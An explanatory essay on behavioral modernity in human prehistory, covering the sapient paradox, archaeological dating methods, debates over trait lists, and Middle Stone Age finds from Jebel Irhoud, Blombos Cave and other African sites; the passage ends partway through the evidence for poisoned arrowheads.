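# Behavioral modernity and the long delay before technological takeoff

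## The timeline and the puzzle of the delay

Behavioral modernity is a disputed archaeological term for a set of behaviors, such as using symbols and planning tools before they are needed, that supposedly show people were like those living today. The idea draws interest because people with skeletons much like ours lived in Africa about 300,000 years ago, but art, ornaments and fast-changing tools became common only after about 50,000 years ago. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, and steam-powered industry about 250 years ago. Researchers disagree about why so much time passed, and some doubt that there was a delay to explain.

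Archaeologists write "ka" for thousands of years ago and use "hominin" for any species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Hominins include *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, and the Denisovans, an Asian group known mostly from DNA. Genetic evidence cited in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* puts the last common ancestor of these three groups at 765 to 550 ka.

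### From the first fossils to the factory

The oldest fossils widely assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. In *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin*, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues described the remains of at least five people from a single layer. Their faces fall within the range of people living today, but their braincases are long and low where ours are round. The term "anatomically modern humans" covers fossils assigned to *Homo sapiens* by their skeletons, regardless of behavior, and its boundary is imprecise. Hublin and colleagues argue that any sharp line between "modern" and earlier members of the lineage depends only on gaps in the fossil record. Later African skulls from Florisbad in South Africa (about 260 ka) and from Omo Kibish and Herto in Ethiopia (about 195 and 160 ka) also differ a good deal from one another, according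 to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*. Before the new dates for Jebel Irhoud appeared in 2017, most accounts of the species began with Omo Kibish.

The Irhoud people hunted gazelle, cracked the bones for marrow and used fire. They also left tools of the Middle Stone Age (MSA), the African archaeological period from about 300 to 30 ka. The typical MSA product is a flake from a prepared core. The toolmaker trims a lump of stone to a chosen shape, then strikes off a flake whose outline is largely determined by the trimming. Excavators have found similar tools of roughly the same age in Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Richter, Grün and colleagues therefore warned against treating any one region as the origin of either the species or the toolkit in *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017).

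Some *Homo sapiens* left Africa early. *Deciphering African late middle Pleistocene hominin diversity* lists skulls from Qafzeh and Skhul, two caves in Israel, dated to between 130,000 and 88,000 years ago. The dispersal that peopled most of the world came later. In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) dated it to about 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, with people in Asia, Europe and Australia by 40,000 years ago.

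The Upper Paleolithic is the Eurasian period from roughly 50 to 12 ka, rich in blades (long, narrow flakes), bone tools, ornaments and art. Its African counterpart is the Later Stone Age. *Expanding the causal menu* summarizes an older standard view that modern behavior arrived in Europe in a sudden "revolution" at the start of the Upper Paleolithic.

All of this happened in the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages. The warmer and steadier Holocene began 11,700 years ago. Settled villages appeared in western Asia around 11,000 years ago, and crops and herds soon after. People in China, Central America and later West Africa began farming local plants. The first cities appeared in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, writing came soon after, and mechanized industry began in Britain in the later eighteenth century.

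### How archaeologists get the dates

Radiocarbon dating is the most familiar method, but it covers only the last part of this timeline. Living things take in radioactive carbon-14 until they die. Half of it then decays every 5,730 years, so a laboratory can calculate the time since death from what remains. After 50,000 years, only about a quarter of one percent is left, and even slight contamination with younger carbon distorts the result. If 1 percent of the carbon in a bone of that age were modern carbon, the bone would appear to be about 36,000 years old. Laboratories therefore treat roughly 50,000 years as the practical limit, which is a problem for dating the start of the Upper Paleolithic, at about that time.

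For older material researchers often turn to luminescence. Natural radiation knocks electrons loose inside crystals such as quartz, and flaws in the crystal trap them. Strong heat or sunlight empties the traps and sets the clock to zero. In the laboratory a researcher heats or illuminates the sample again, measures the light it gives off and converts that into the total dose of radiation since the clock last started. The age is then a division:

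age = total dose absorbed ÷ dose received per year

At Jebel Irhoud, the difficulty was estimating the yearly radiation dose. Richter and colleagues dated 14 flints that ancient fires had heated. Gamma rays from the surrounding sediment supplied between 41 and 74 percent of each flint's yearly dose, but the sediment was uneven, and readings from 47 small radiation meters varied by 8 to 14 percent within a layer. The individual ages ranged from 240 to 378 ka. The six flints from the layer with the fossils gave a weighted average of 315 ± 34 ka, which means a 95 percent chance that the true age lies between 247 and 383 ka. Random scatter accounted for only 11,000 years of the error, so dating more flints would have done little to reduce it.

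Uranium-series dating measures the decay of uranium into thorium. Water carries dissolved uranium but almost no thorium, so a new stalagmite, or a mineral crust over a cave painting, starts with uranium but almost no thorium. Thorium then builds up at a known rate as the uranium decays. The method reaches back about half a million years. Teeth and bones are harder to date because they absorb uranium after burial, at a rate nobody can observe. For these, researchers combine the method with electron spin resonance, which also measures trapped electrons, and test different assumptions about the rate of uptake.

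Volcanic ash can be dated much more precisely, using the decay of potassium to argon. At Gademotta in Ethiopia, ash above MSA tools dates to 275 ± 6 ka. That error is less than a fifth of the one at Jebel Irhoud, but the ash gives only a minimum age for the tools beneath it.

The stated error on a date covers only the sources of error that the researchers considered, and the dating of Jebel Irhoud shows how much they can miss. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* traces the site's dates from about 40 ka, for what the first describer took to be an African Neanderthal, to 190–90 ka and then to about 160 ka. The last date came from one human tooth, with a stated error of 16,000 years. Its weak point was the yearly radiation dose, which was based on a small sediment sample from an uncertain spot. Richter and colleagues recalculated the tooth's age using radiation measured in the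 intact deposit and got 286 ± 32 ka, a change nearly eight times the original stated error.

### Renfrew's "sapient paradox"

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew gave the puzzle its best-known name, the "sapient paradox". He divided human development into two phases. In the "speciation phase", genes and culture evolved together until the species had its present form. In the "tectonic phase" that followed, named from the Greek for carpenter, people developed villages, property, money and writing while their genes hardly changed.

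Renfrew based his argument for a nearly fixed genetic basis on the dispersal. The people who left Africa scattered to different continents and lost contact, yet all their descendants share the capacity for language. He found it hard to see how that could be so unless they already had the capacity when they left. On this view, a child born 60,000 years ago would have had much the same innate abilities as a child born now. In *The Concept of Evolution as Applied to the Development of Human Cultures* (2011), he extended the comparison to a baby born 100,000 years ago. The inference from language is reasonable for the time of the dispersal, but it doesn't help with the 200,000 years before that, because a capacity that arose 70,000 years ago would leave the same pattern in living people as one that arose 300,000 years ago.

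If the abilities were in place, it seems strange that nearly everything people built with them came so late. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, Renfrew (2013) asked, "So what took so long?" He conceded some early signs, such as the shell beads and engraved ochre (an iron-rich pigment) from Blombos Cave in South Africa at about 70 ka, but called them meagre. He treated cave art in France and Spain as an exception and otherwise saw few radical changes before farming.

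The length of the delay depends on which version of the paradox one reads. In the 2006 lecture, the tectonic phase starts with the dispersal from Africa. In the 2013 version, it starts with farming, 10,000 years ago, and the genetic basis goes back 200,000 years, which makes a gap of 190,000 years. In *The sapient paradox*, a review of a volume Renfrew co-edited, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) wrote of "well over 50 000 years". Counting from Jebel Irhoud adds roughly 100,000 years to the 2013 figure.

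Critics have disputed the premise as well as the arithmetic. Discover Magazine's *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation* attacks the idea that the human genome has not changed for 50,000 years. Donald considered two reasons there might be no paradox. Ice-age climate may have ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago, or Renfrew may have undercounted the boats, paintings and sculpture made during the supposed delay. He still thought the acceleration of the last 10,000 years was real and needed explaining.

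### Several gaps under one name

The delay has at least three possible starting points: the first *Homo sapiens* fossils, the Upper Paleolithic, and the rounding of the braincase. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz used scans of fossil skulls to reconstruct the shape of the space inside. Brain size was already within today's range at Jebel Irhoud, at around 1,400 milliliters. Shape changed gradually, and only skulls younger than 35,000 years were as round as those of living people, so the team placed the arrival of the modern form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

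That window is wide because the sample of 20 skulls included four from 120 to 115 ka and then none until 36 ka, according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018). Specialists also disagree about whether a rounder skull means a different brain. Work on the Herto fossils, described in a news release carried by Popular Archaeology (2022), attributes the difference in skull shape to the growth of the face.

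The table gives the years from each start to each of three possible ends, using round dates.

| Start | To the Upper Paleolithic (50 ka) | To farming (11 ka) | To industry (0.25 ka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fossils (300 ka) | 250,000 | 289,000 | about 300,000 |
| Modern braincase shape (100–35 ka) | between 50,000 and −15,000 | 89,000 to 24,000 | about 100,000 to 35,000 |
| Upper Paleolithic (50 ka) | – | 39,000 | about 50,000 |

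The negative figure means that the braincase may have reached its modern shape after the Upper Paleolithic had begun. Dating error matters most in the top row, where the gap could be anywhere from 197,000 to 333,000 years, given the 95 percent range for Jebel Irhoud. The width of that range is larger than any figure in the two rows below. New fossils can only push the start of that gap further back.

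An explanation for one interval in the table may not explain another. A change in the brain at 50 ka, if there was one, could account for the 250,000 years between the first Homo sapiens fossils and the Upper Paleolithic. It would not explain the next 39,000 years, when people painted caves but did not farm, or the nearly 11,000 years between the first farms and the first factories. The table also combines evidence from different regions. Its fossils are from Africa, its Upper Paleolithic is from Eurasia, its first farmers are from western Asia, and its first factories are from Britain. No single population lived through the whole sequence in one place.

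### What people could do and what they did

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing what people could learn or invent in favorable conditions (capacity) from what they did and left behind (performance).

Literacy shows the difference between having an ability and using it. Renfrew lists reading and writing among the skills that everyone has to learn, along with swimming and riding a bicycle. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, so nobody could read for more than 98 percent of the time since Jebel Irhoud. Yet children with no literate ancestors learn to read when someone teaches them, and no one attributes the spread of reading to a genetic mutation. Similarly, Aboriginal Australians continued to live by hunting and gathering long after farmers had filled much of Eurasia, but this does not imply that they lacked the ability to farm.

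A pierced shell with wear from a string shows that somebody at that date could make and wear a bead, but a layer without beads shows very little about what its occupants could have made. A teacher can find out whether a living child is able to learn to read, but nobody can do the same with a child from Jebel Irhoud, so archaeologists have to infer capacity from performance with no independent check.

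The rival accounts of the delay differ mainly over when the capacity for modern behavior arose. Richard Klein, an American paleoanthropologist, has argued that human culture stemmed from a single genetic change, according to *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*; in his account, the change came late and altered the brain. Gradualists hold that people in Africa developed modern behavior gradually during the Middle Stone Age, long before the Upper Paleolithic. Other archaeologists see a patchwork, in which groups in different places took up and dropped such behaviors without ever crossing a threshold. A fourth account holds that the capacity existed early and attributes the delay to small and scattered populations, the difficulty of passing skills on intact, or a climate too unstable for farming. It is the account that invites comparison with what AI forecasters call an overhang, an ability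 that builds up unused until a missing piece arrives.

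## Trait lists and the dispute over what counts as modern behavior

For decades, archaeologists used a checklist of traits that leave physical evidence to work out when people first behaved as we do. They based it on the Upper Paleolithic of Europe because prehistoric archaeology began there. The archaeologist John Shea gives a typical version in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011): blades, carved bone tools, projectile weapons, personal ornaments, art, long-distance trade, burial rituals, architecture, food storage, fishing and the hunting of small prey. Archaeologists attributed a site with enough of these traits to "behaviorally modern" people.

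A checklist drawn from one region gives that region a head start. Sites in Africa passed or failed according to how closely they resembled sites in France. In 2000 the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks drew up a replacement that took in the African evidence, partly to show that many supposedly European inventions had African precursors. Meneganzin and Currie (2022), in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*, give its four headings:

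- abstract thinking, or acting on ideas not tied to one time or place;
- planning depth, or forming strategies from past experience and carrying them out as a group;
- innovativeness in behavior, technology and the economy;
- symbolic behavior, or letting arbitrary signs stand for things and ideas.

Each heading had its own archaeological signs, which still came from particular places. The archaeologist Francesco d'Errico objected that nobody had checked these signs against the range of known human societies. Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean added in 2003 that some items had no clear connection with modern minds. Seasonal movement was on the lists, for example, although other animals also move with the seasons. Henshilwood and Marean proposed relying on symbol use alone. Meneganzin and Currie find this circular, because if researchers work out what symbols look like from objects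 made by *Homo sapiens*, objects made by *Homo sapiens* are bound to qualify.

### From an object to a mind

Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, tabulated the mental abilities that researchers have inferred from different kinds of object. Researchers have cited beads and other ornaments as evidence for language, symbolic behavior, complex communication, working memory, creative thought and "systematising" thought. Since they infer six different abilities from the same kind of object, their conclusions probably depend largely on the theory each researcher starts with.

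Scrape marks on a lump of ochre are good evidence that somebody made red powder. The purpose of the powder is less certain, since ochre can go into glue, help tan leather or keep off insects. Even if the maker used it to paint a pattern on a shield, the shield's owner may have wanted to show membership of a group or only to look frightening.

If the pattern on the ochre did announce group membership, researchers still disagree about whether understanding it required a sophisticated "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others think and intend. Clive Gamble, Robin Dunbar and John Gowlett argue that such a sign does require it, because viewers must recognize that the owner means to tell them something. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) argue in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* that a viewer who keeps seeing the pattern on the same people can learn what it signifies by association. Even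 if the sign did require theory of mind, the ochre would not show when people first had that ability.

Much of the case for a late change in the mind depends on the absence of certain artifacts. Richard Klein, for example, supports a late date by pointing out that most Middle Stone Age sites have no proposed symbolic artifacts. Stibbard-Hawkes calls the error in such arguments "denying the antecedent". Even if everyone who carved a figurine had a modern mind, people who carved none may have had one too. The argument works only if people with modern minds always leave figurines or something like them.

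The archaeologist Steven Mithen openly assumes that people who expressed themselves would sometimes have used bone or stone, because he finds it "intuitively unlikely" that they used only perishable materials. Kelly and colleagues provisionally adopted a similar premise in 2023 and concluded that the capacity for culture appeared between 195,000 and 130,000 years ago. Without that premise, the capacity could have appeared earlier.

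More often, researchers assume without saying so that early people lacked an ability unless some object shows they had it. Stibbard-Hawkes calls this assumption the "primitive null." After finding 476,000-year-old joined timbers in Zambia, the lead excavator told an interviewer that he would never have thought people before *Homo sapiens* could plan such a thing. Stibbard-Hawkes concedes that the assumption has some basis, because our common ancestor with chimpanzees was probably more like other apes than like us. But that ancestor lived at least five million years ago, so it is weak evidence of what people could do 300,000 years ago.

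### The Hadza against the list

Archaeologists can test the premise on living people, whose abilities are not in doubt. The Hadza of northern Tanzania have a complex language, myths, rituals and music. Until the early 2000s, most of those living in the bush got more than 90 percent of their calories from foraging. Stibbard-Hawkes, who has worked among them since 2012, compiled records of 90 kinds of objects they make or use. The table compares their customs with some of the usual items on trait lists.

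| Item | Hadza practice |
|---|---|
| Painting | Their territory contains rock art, but no account in over a century describes them making it |
| Pigment | No record of dye use |
| Carved figurines | None in bone or ivory; children model dolls from unfired clay |
| Elaborate burial | A collapsed hut or a shallow hollow, with no marker and at most a gourd or digging stick |
| Ornaments | Many necklaces, worn as remedies |
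| Musical instruments | Several types |
| Exchange | Regular trade with farmers and herders |

Under strict scoring, the Hadza would fail the first four items but pass the others. Stibbard-Hawkes notes that some objects they make would satisfy even Klein's narrow definition of a symbol. But an excavator would find few of them, because only two kinds of Hadza symbolic object contain anything likely to last, not counting objects with traded materials. The other two groups in the comparison, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana, don't carve bone figurines either, and there are no records of rock painting by them.

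The Hadza refute the claim that modern people always leave such things, but they don't refute a weaker claim. Although one people without figurines is no surprise, a whole continent without them for 100,000 years might be. If people had the ability, conditions should have favored using it somewhere over so much time and space. Sterelny and Hiscock set out this argument but reject its conclusion.

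Suppose, for illustration, that people with fully modern minds leave an ornament at one site in 20. By chance alone, 20 sites in a row would lack ornaments 36 percent of the time, but a hundred in a row would lack them less than 1 percent of the time. With enough sites, the absence of ornaments becomes real evidence against fully modern minds. But this calculation assumes a known rate and independent sites. The rate depends on local custom, how often people move, and the soil. Sites left by one tradition are not independent, because if its people never carve bone, a hundred of their camps will all lack carved bone, however able the people are.

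Stibbard-Hawkes's reply to critics, *Hominin cognition* (2025), describes the 21 published commentaries as broadly supporting or expanding the original conclusions. One dissenting commentary, *The cognitive and evolutionary science of behavioural modernity goes beyond material chronology* (2025), argues that researchers no longer rely on dated artifacts alone, but also use psychology, neuroscience and genetics, and test their theories with mathematical models. That is a fair description of the field, but the artifacts still cannot supply the date, so those other sources would have to.

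### Shea's proposal to measure variability

Shea wanted to drop the concept. While excavating at Omo Kibish in Ethiopia in 2002, Shea, who makes stone tools himself, noticed nothing primitive about the 195,000-year-old tools there. Their makers had worked many kinds of rock skillfully. He concluded that "modern" was a poor scientific category because it has only two values and because modern people do not always leave evidence of being modern. People alive today who knock a few flakes off a river pebble often produce tools that nobody can tell from those of *Homo habilis*, a hominin of about two million years ago.

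He proposed studying behavioral variability instead, meaning the range of different ways in which people do things. His measure used five "modes" of working stone that the British archaeologist Grahame Clark had defined in 1969:

1. flakes struck from pebbles as needed;
2. large cutting tools worked on both faces, such as hand axes;
3. flakes from prepared cores;
4. blades struck one after another from a cone-shaped core;
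5. microliths, small geometric pieces made to fit into a handle or shaft.

Shea recorded which modes were present in each assemblage, or set of tools found together. The sites date from 284 to 6 ka and are all in eastern Africa, which has the longest continuous record of our species. He found that the mix of modes varied widely from the start and went on varying. New modes did not accumulate over time, as they should have if modern behavior had developed gradually, or appear together, as they should have if it had arrived in a revolution. His technical paper, *Homo sapiens is as homo sapiens was* (2011), concludes that these results falsify the belief that the oldest *Homo sapiens* differed significantly in behavioral variability from people after 50 ka.

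That conclusion covers more than Shea measured. Clark's scheme records only whether a mode is present, so an assemblage with three microliths gets the same mark as one with three thousand. It leaves out beads, boats and the ground-edge axes that people in Australia were making more than 30,000 years ago. Shea called it a "crude instrument" and a first step, and he acknowledged that recent stone-tool users worldwide show a wider range than his African sample. His results are good evidence against a sudden change in how eastern Africans worked stone, but much weaker evidence about the rest of their behavior. Meneganzin and Currie similarly object that anyone who measures variability must first decide what to count, which can bring back the problems of the trait list.

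Shea also argued in *American Scientist* that because anthropologists have never found a living population with a limited capacity for varied behavior, there is no reason to think one ever existed among *Homo sapiens*. This has the same weakness as Renfrew's argument from language, because an ability that everyone has today could still have arisen late. Shea added that predators and rivals would quickly have eliminated people with such limits. But competition removes the less able only when abler people live alongside them, and nobody would have had that advantage before the new ability arose. A late mutation like the one Klein proposed would also have spread through rapid selection.

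### Redefining the term or retiring it

Despite their title, Sterelny and Hiscock keep the term but change its meaning. For them, a population becomes behaviorally modern when its way of life falls within the range that ethnographers have documented among mobile foragers. The Hadza therefore qualify by definition, whether or not they make figurines. On the evidence so far, *Homo sapiens* qualified by Marine Isotope Stage 3 or 2 at the latest, two climatic periods that together span about 57 to 14 ka.

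By then people had bows, harpoons and fitted clothing, and they used materials from far away. Sterelny and Hiscock give particular weight to lasting regional differences that no physical barrier explains. Toolmakers in northern Australia, for instance, made hafted axes with ground edges when people in the south did not. Big collective works, such as large fish traps and long fences for driving game, still seem to be missing, since all the evidence for them comes from the Holocene.

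The definition rests on an argument that people's way of life is an unreliable guide to their individual ability. If an animal learns from others only what it could have worked out alone, its behavior is a fair guide to its ability. Claudio Tennie, who studies the evolution of culture, calls what an animal could work out alone its "zone of latent solutions". Human learning, however, is cumulative. People inherit techniques that none of them could have invented alone, so what they do depends increasingly on what earlier generations discovered and passed on. Sterelny and Hiscock call this a "decoupling" of ways of life from individual capacity, and they think it began well before the MSA.

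Group size is one of Sterelny and Hiscock's examples. Dunbar has argued that brain size limits how many relationships an animal can manage, and that a human can know about 120 people well and keep rough track of 800 to 1,000. Sterelny and Hiscock reply that names, kinship terms and styles of dress help people remember who is who. A society could therefore grow without any change in its members' brains.

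They describe four influences that strengthened one another:

- contact between groups, which spread inventions and made them harder to lose;
- childhoods with time to play and practice;
- techniques that led to others, as cord made nets, snares and bows possible;
- flexible brains, which develop differently according to what people learn, as happens with reading.

Such a process could produce a slow and uneven record without any late mutation. But Sterelny and Hiscock claim only that the evidence does not rule this explanation out, and they allow that genetic changes may have contributed. The evidence does not rule out a modest rise in ability either. Those who favor a late change tend to assume that an ability was absent until an object is found that required it. Sterelny and Hiscock assume equal ability until a difference is proven, and there is no way to tell from the objects which assumption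 is right.

Sterelny and Hiscock's definition also has the drawback of depending on which forager societies survived long enough for ethnographers to meet them. They accept that this is partly an accident of history, but argue that features shared by many separate peoples are unlikely to be accidental. Unless older evidence turns up, the delay on their definition is still long, at more than 240,000 years from Jebel Irhoud to the start of Stage 3. But it is now a delay in reaching a way of life, which need not have anything to do with the brain.

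Others would give up the term. In 2026, fifteen years after Shea's critique, Anton Killin made "a case for concept retirement" in *Biological Theory*. Meneganzin (2025) had already answered Shea and another critic, Duilio Garofoli, in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*. Meneganzin accepts that the concept needs tidying and perhaps a new name, but argues that the critics' objections do not eliminate the transition it was meant to describe.

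In an earlier paper, she and Currie blame the trouble on what they call the "Rubicon expectation". Researchers expect a clear boundary, so they sort populations into those that had crossed it and those that had not, and they give unusually early finds special prominence. If practices came and went at different times in different places, a lone early engraving is not very surprising, and it is harder to explain why such practices eventually lasted.

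Meneganzin and Currie still see a large difference between the archaeological records of 300–200 ka and 100–50 ka, with the later one showing more flexible and complex ways of life. Shea's results are compatible with that, because people in eastern Africa could have kept using the same five ways of working stone while they began to wear beads, fit handles to more of their tools and carry stone over longer distances.

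## Finds from the African Middle Stone Age

In 2000, two papers drew opposite conclusions about Africa before 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein argued that fully modern behavior arose between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, through a mutation in the same period. He held that earlier people made much the same informal tools everywhere, buried their dead simply and left no clear art or ornaments. McBrearty and Brooks rejected that view in *The revolution that wasn't*, which included their African trait list. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reprints extracts from both papers.

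McBrearty and Brooks pointed out that many parts of the supposed revolution were already present in the Middle Stone Age (MSA), tens of thousands of years before it was thought to have happened. Their examples included blades, bone tools, long-distance trade and pigment. These appeared at sites far apart in place and time, rather than together as a revolution would require. McBrearty and Brooks inferred that people in Africa developed these behaviors gradually and later carried them to other continents. They dated the start of this process to 300–250 ka, when MSA tools first appear, and subsequent dating of Jebel Irhoud fits that well.

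The scattered first appearances of these practices are good evidence against a single sudden start but weaker evidence of accumulation, which also requires people to have kept older practices while adding new ones.

Klein held that any claim of art or similar evidence before 50 ka had to rest on "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects from deeply stratified, sealed contexts", meaning layers that later material could not have entered. This standard is a fair test of the finds below because he set it before most of them were published.

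### Stone and pigment before 150 ka

The oldest of these finds come from Olorgesailie, a basin in the Rift Valley of southern Kenya. In 2018 Brooks, Richard Potts and colleagues described MSA sites there from about 320 to 295 ka, using argon dating of volcanic material and uranium-series dating. The occupants made points and prepared cores, some of them from obsidian (volcanic glass) whose sources lay 25 to 50 kilometers away or farther. They either traveled long distances for the obsidian or got it through exchange with other groups, and the distance alone does not show which. They also collected iron-rich rocks and worked them for red pigment. Excavators have not found human fossils with these tools, so the makers may not have been *Homo sapiens*.

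Pigment use may be older still. *Middle Stone Age Ochre Processing and Behavioural Complexity* lists possible grindstones with ochre stains from the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya, in layers between 500,000 and 284,000 years old. It also lists shaped sandstone mortars from Sai Island in Sudan, from about 180,000 years ago. According to *Patterns of change and continuity in ochre use*, ochre becomes ubiquitous at Middle Stone Age sites only after 100,000 years ago.

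At Pinnacle Point, on the south coast of South Africa, Curtis Marean and colleagues found shellfish remains, worked pigment and very small blades in a cave layer dated to 164 ± 12 ka by luminescence and uranium-series methods. When they published in 2007, the earliest other evidence of people eating seafood was about 40,000 years younger. Two years later, Kyle Brown and colleagues showed that toolmakers there had heated silcrete, a tough local stone, before flaking it. Heating makes silcrete easier to flake, but the toolmaker has to warm and cool it slowly to keep it from cracking. The practice was common by about 72 ka, with traces as early as 164 ka. It is harder to dismiss as evidence of planning than pigment is, because heating the stone has no obvious use except to prepare it for flaking.

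### Shell beads in Morocco

The oldest known beads come from Bizmoune Cave in southwestern Morocco, where excavators found 33 pierced sea-snail shells, many of them in a layer that uranium-series dating puts at 142,000 years or older. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* gives the beads' age as about 142,000 years, while *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (Campmas, Lebon and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 147,000. Either figure makes the beads roughly 100,000 years older than the Upper Paleolithic.

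Most early bead sites have yielded very few beads. *An Early Instance of Upper Palaeolithic Personal Ornamentation from China* lists two from Skhul in Israel and one from Oued Djebbana in Algeria, and holes in only one or two shells could be accidental. El Mnasra, a cave near Rabat, has the largest MSA bead collection in Africa. Campmas and colleagues studied 281 shells of three small species from a single unit there. A statistical model combining luminescence and electron spin resonance dates places the start of the unit between 115 and 94 ka and its end between 102 and 74 ka.

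The team gives three reasons for thinking that people brought the shells into the cave. The unit contains no marine deposits, and the sea was lower then than it is today. The snails were too small to be worth eating. And 154 of the shells have smoothed hole edges, ground facets or traces of pigment. The team also collected shells of the same family from a fossil shore deposit 8.5 kilometers away, to see what natural processes do to them. Honey badgers had dug large burrows through the cave floor, so the team left out 26 shells from disturbed sediment.

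Many of the El Mnasra shells have no hole, though some of these are worn. Campmas and colleagues suggest that people attached them to something without stringing them. The worn, pierced shells are strong evidence of ornaments, but people might only have picked up and kept the unpierced shells that show no wear.

### Blombos Cave

Blombos Cave, on the South African coast about 300 kilometers east of Cape Town, has the fullest record of these behaviors in one place. Its MSA layers run from about 101 to 72 ka. They are covered by wind-blown sand that dates to about 70 ka and contains no artifacts, and the next traces of people above it are only 2,000 years old. Younger objects would have had to pass through that sand to reach the MSA layers.

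In 2008 excavators found two large abalone shells lying 16 centimeters apart, with a red compound on their inner surfaces and tools around them. Henshilwood (2011), in *A 100,000-Year-Old Ochre-Processing Workshop at Blombos Cave, South Africa*, reports two independent dates. Luminescence on quartz grains in the surrounding sand gave 101 ± 4 ka. Carbonate lumps that formed in the sand after its burial gave a uranium-series age of more than 92 ka, which is a minimum for everything in the layer. From residues and wear, Henshilwood's team reconstructed the work:

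1. People rubbed pieces of ochre on quartzite slabs to make red powder, and struck chips off other pieces and crushed them.
2. They crushed mammal bone, after apparently heating some of it to draw out the marrow fat.
3. They put the ochre, bone and charcoal into the shells with a liquid.
4. They stirred gently, leaving fine scratches inside one of the shells.

A bone from a dog-like animal, with ochre on its broken tip, may have been used to stir the ochre mixture. The ochre came from at least several kilometers away. Someone used one grinding stone on a yellow mineral, struck flakes from it, then used it again on red ochre. That suggests the people at Blombos had made such mixtures before.

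Nobody knows what the mixture was for. The chemists found no resin or wax, so it was probably not glue. It may have been used to decorate or protect skin or some other surface. Henshilwood credits the makers with long-term planning and an elementary knowledge of chemistry. The ingredients and containers clearly show planning, but the claim about chemistry may go too far, because people can follow a recipe without knowing why it works.

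The same phase, 101–94 ka, contained ten pieces of ochre engraved with geometric designs. A thin layer from about 85 to 82 ka contained none. Eight more engraved pieces came from layers dated to 77–73 ka, which belong to the Still Bay, a technocomplex (a set of tool types and methods that recurs at many sites within a limited time and region). The Still Bay layers at Blombos also contained leaf-shaped stone points, bone awls and 67 beads made from the shells of a small estuary snail. People may have stopped engraving between the two phases, or they may only have visited less, since the thin layer has few signs of occupation of any kind.

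A researcher found one Still Bay object in the laboratory while sorting stone waste excavated in 2011. Henshilwood, d'Errico and colleagues (2018), in *An abstract drawing from the 73,000-year-old levels at Blombos Cave*, describe it as a silcrete flake less than four centimeters long, with six roughly parallel red lines crossed by three curved ones. To find out how the lines were made, the team marked other flakes with ochre crayons and with brushes dipped in ochre paint. The paint left solid lines with clean edges, while the crayons left broken, streaky lines with loose powder in the hollows, like those on the ancient flake. The lines on the ancient flake stop abruptly at its edges, so the pattern once extended further across a larger stone, which people had earlier used for grinding ochre.

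Henshilwood and colleagues drew more and longer lines than those on the flake and produced less than a milligram of powder, so the marks are a deliberate drawing rather than a by-product of making it. No test on the stone can show whether the lines stood for anything. Similar cross-hatching on engraved ochre from the same cave, some of it more than 20,000 years older, makes an idle scribble less likely but does not show what, if anything, the lines meant.

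In *New Blombos Cave evidence supports a multistep evolutionary scenario*, Francesco d'Errico and colleagues report that people also brought eye-catching sea shells, unpierced or with natural holes, to the cave between 100 and 73 ka. They propose that people collected shells as amulets or something similar before beginning to string them. This sequence is plausible for Blombos, but it can't describe Africa as a whole because strung beads in Morocco are older than any of these shells.

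Blombos largely meets Klein's standard. The layers are deep and sealed, and the engravings are patterned. Eighteen engraved pieces may not count as "relatively large numbers", but 67 matching beads probably do. Anyone who still places a decisive mutation at 50 ka has to argue that people could make beads and drawings and store pigments without it.

### Bone points, arrows and poison

The finds at Katanda, on the Semliki River in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are much more open to doubt. In 1995 Brooks, John Yellen and colleagues reported finely barbed bone points there, along with the remains of large catfish. They put the age at about 90,000 years, using electron spin resonance on hippopotamus teeth and luminescence on sand. If that is right, people had specialized fishing gear some 40,000 years before the Upper Paleolithic. But very similar points from Ishango, a few kilometers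 upstream, date to around 25,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found almost nothing like them from the time between. The dates are for the teeth and the sand, so they apply to the points only if all three entered the ground together. Katanda will remain weak evidence until archaeologists find barbed points at a second site of the same age.

Early bone tools are known from both northern and southern Africa. *90,000 year-old specialised bone technology in the Aterian Middle Stone Age* describes a specialized bone tool from Dar es-Soltan 1, a cave in Morocco. At Sibudu, a rock shelter in eastern South Africa, Lucinda Backwell and colleagues found slender bone points in layers that luminescence dating puts between about 70 and 60 ka. The points closely match the bone arrowheads of recent southern African hunters in size and shape. Small stone pieces of similar age have damage and glue residues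 where one would expect them on arrow tips. No bow of that age survives, so archery is inferred from the tips being too light to do much harm on a spear.

In January 2026, Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard published more direct evidence, from Umhlatuzana Rock Shelter in the same region, in *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa*. They tested ten backed microliths, small stone tools with one edge blunted for gluing to a shaft. The tools belong to the Howiesons Poort, the technocomplex that followed the Still Bay, and come from a level dated by luminescence to 60 ± 3.5 ka. The researchers dissolved less than a tenth of a milligram of residue from each tool, separated its compounds and compared them with a reference library. They identified buphanidrine, a poison found in the bulbs of certain southern African plants, on five of the ten tools. The most likely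 source is *Boophone disticha*, which Afrikaans speakers call *gifbol*, or "poison bulb".

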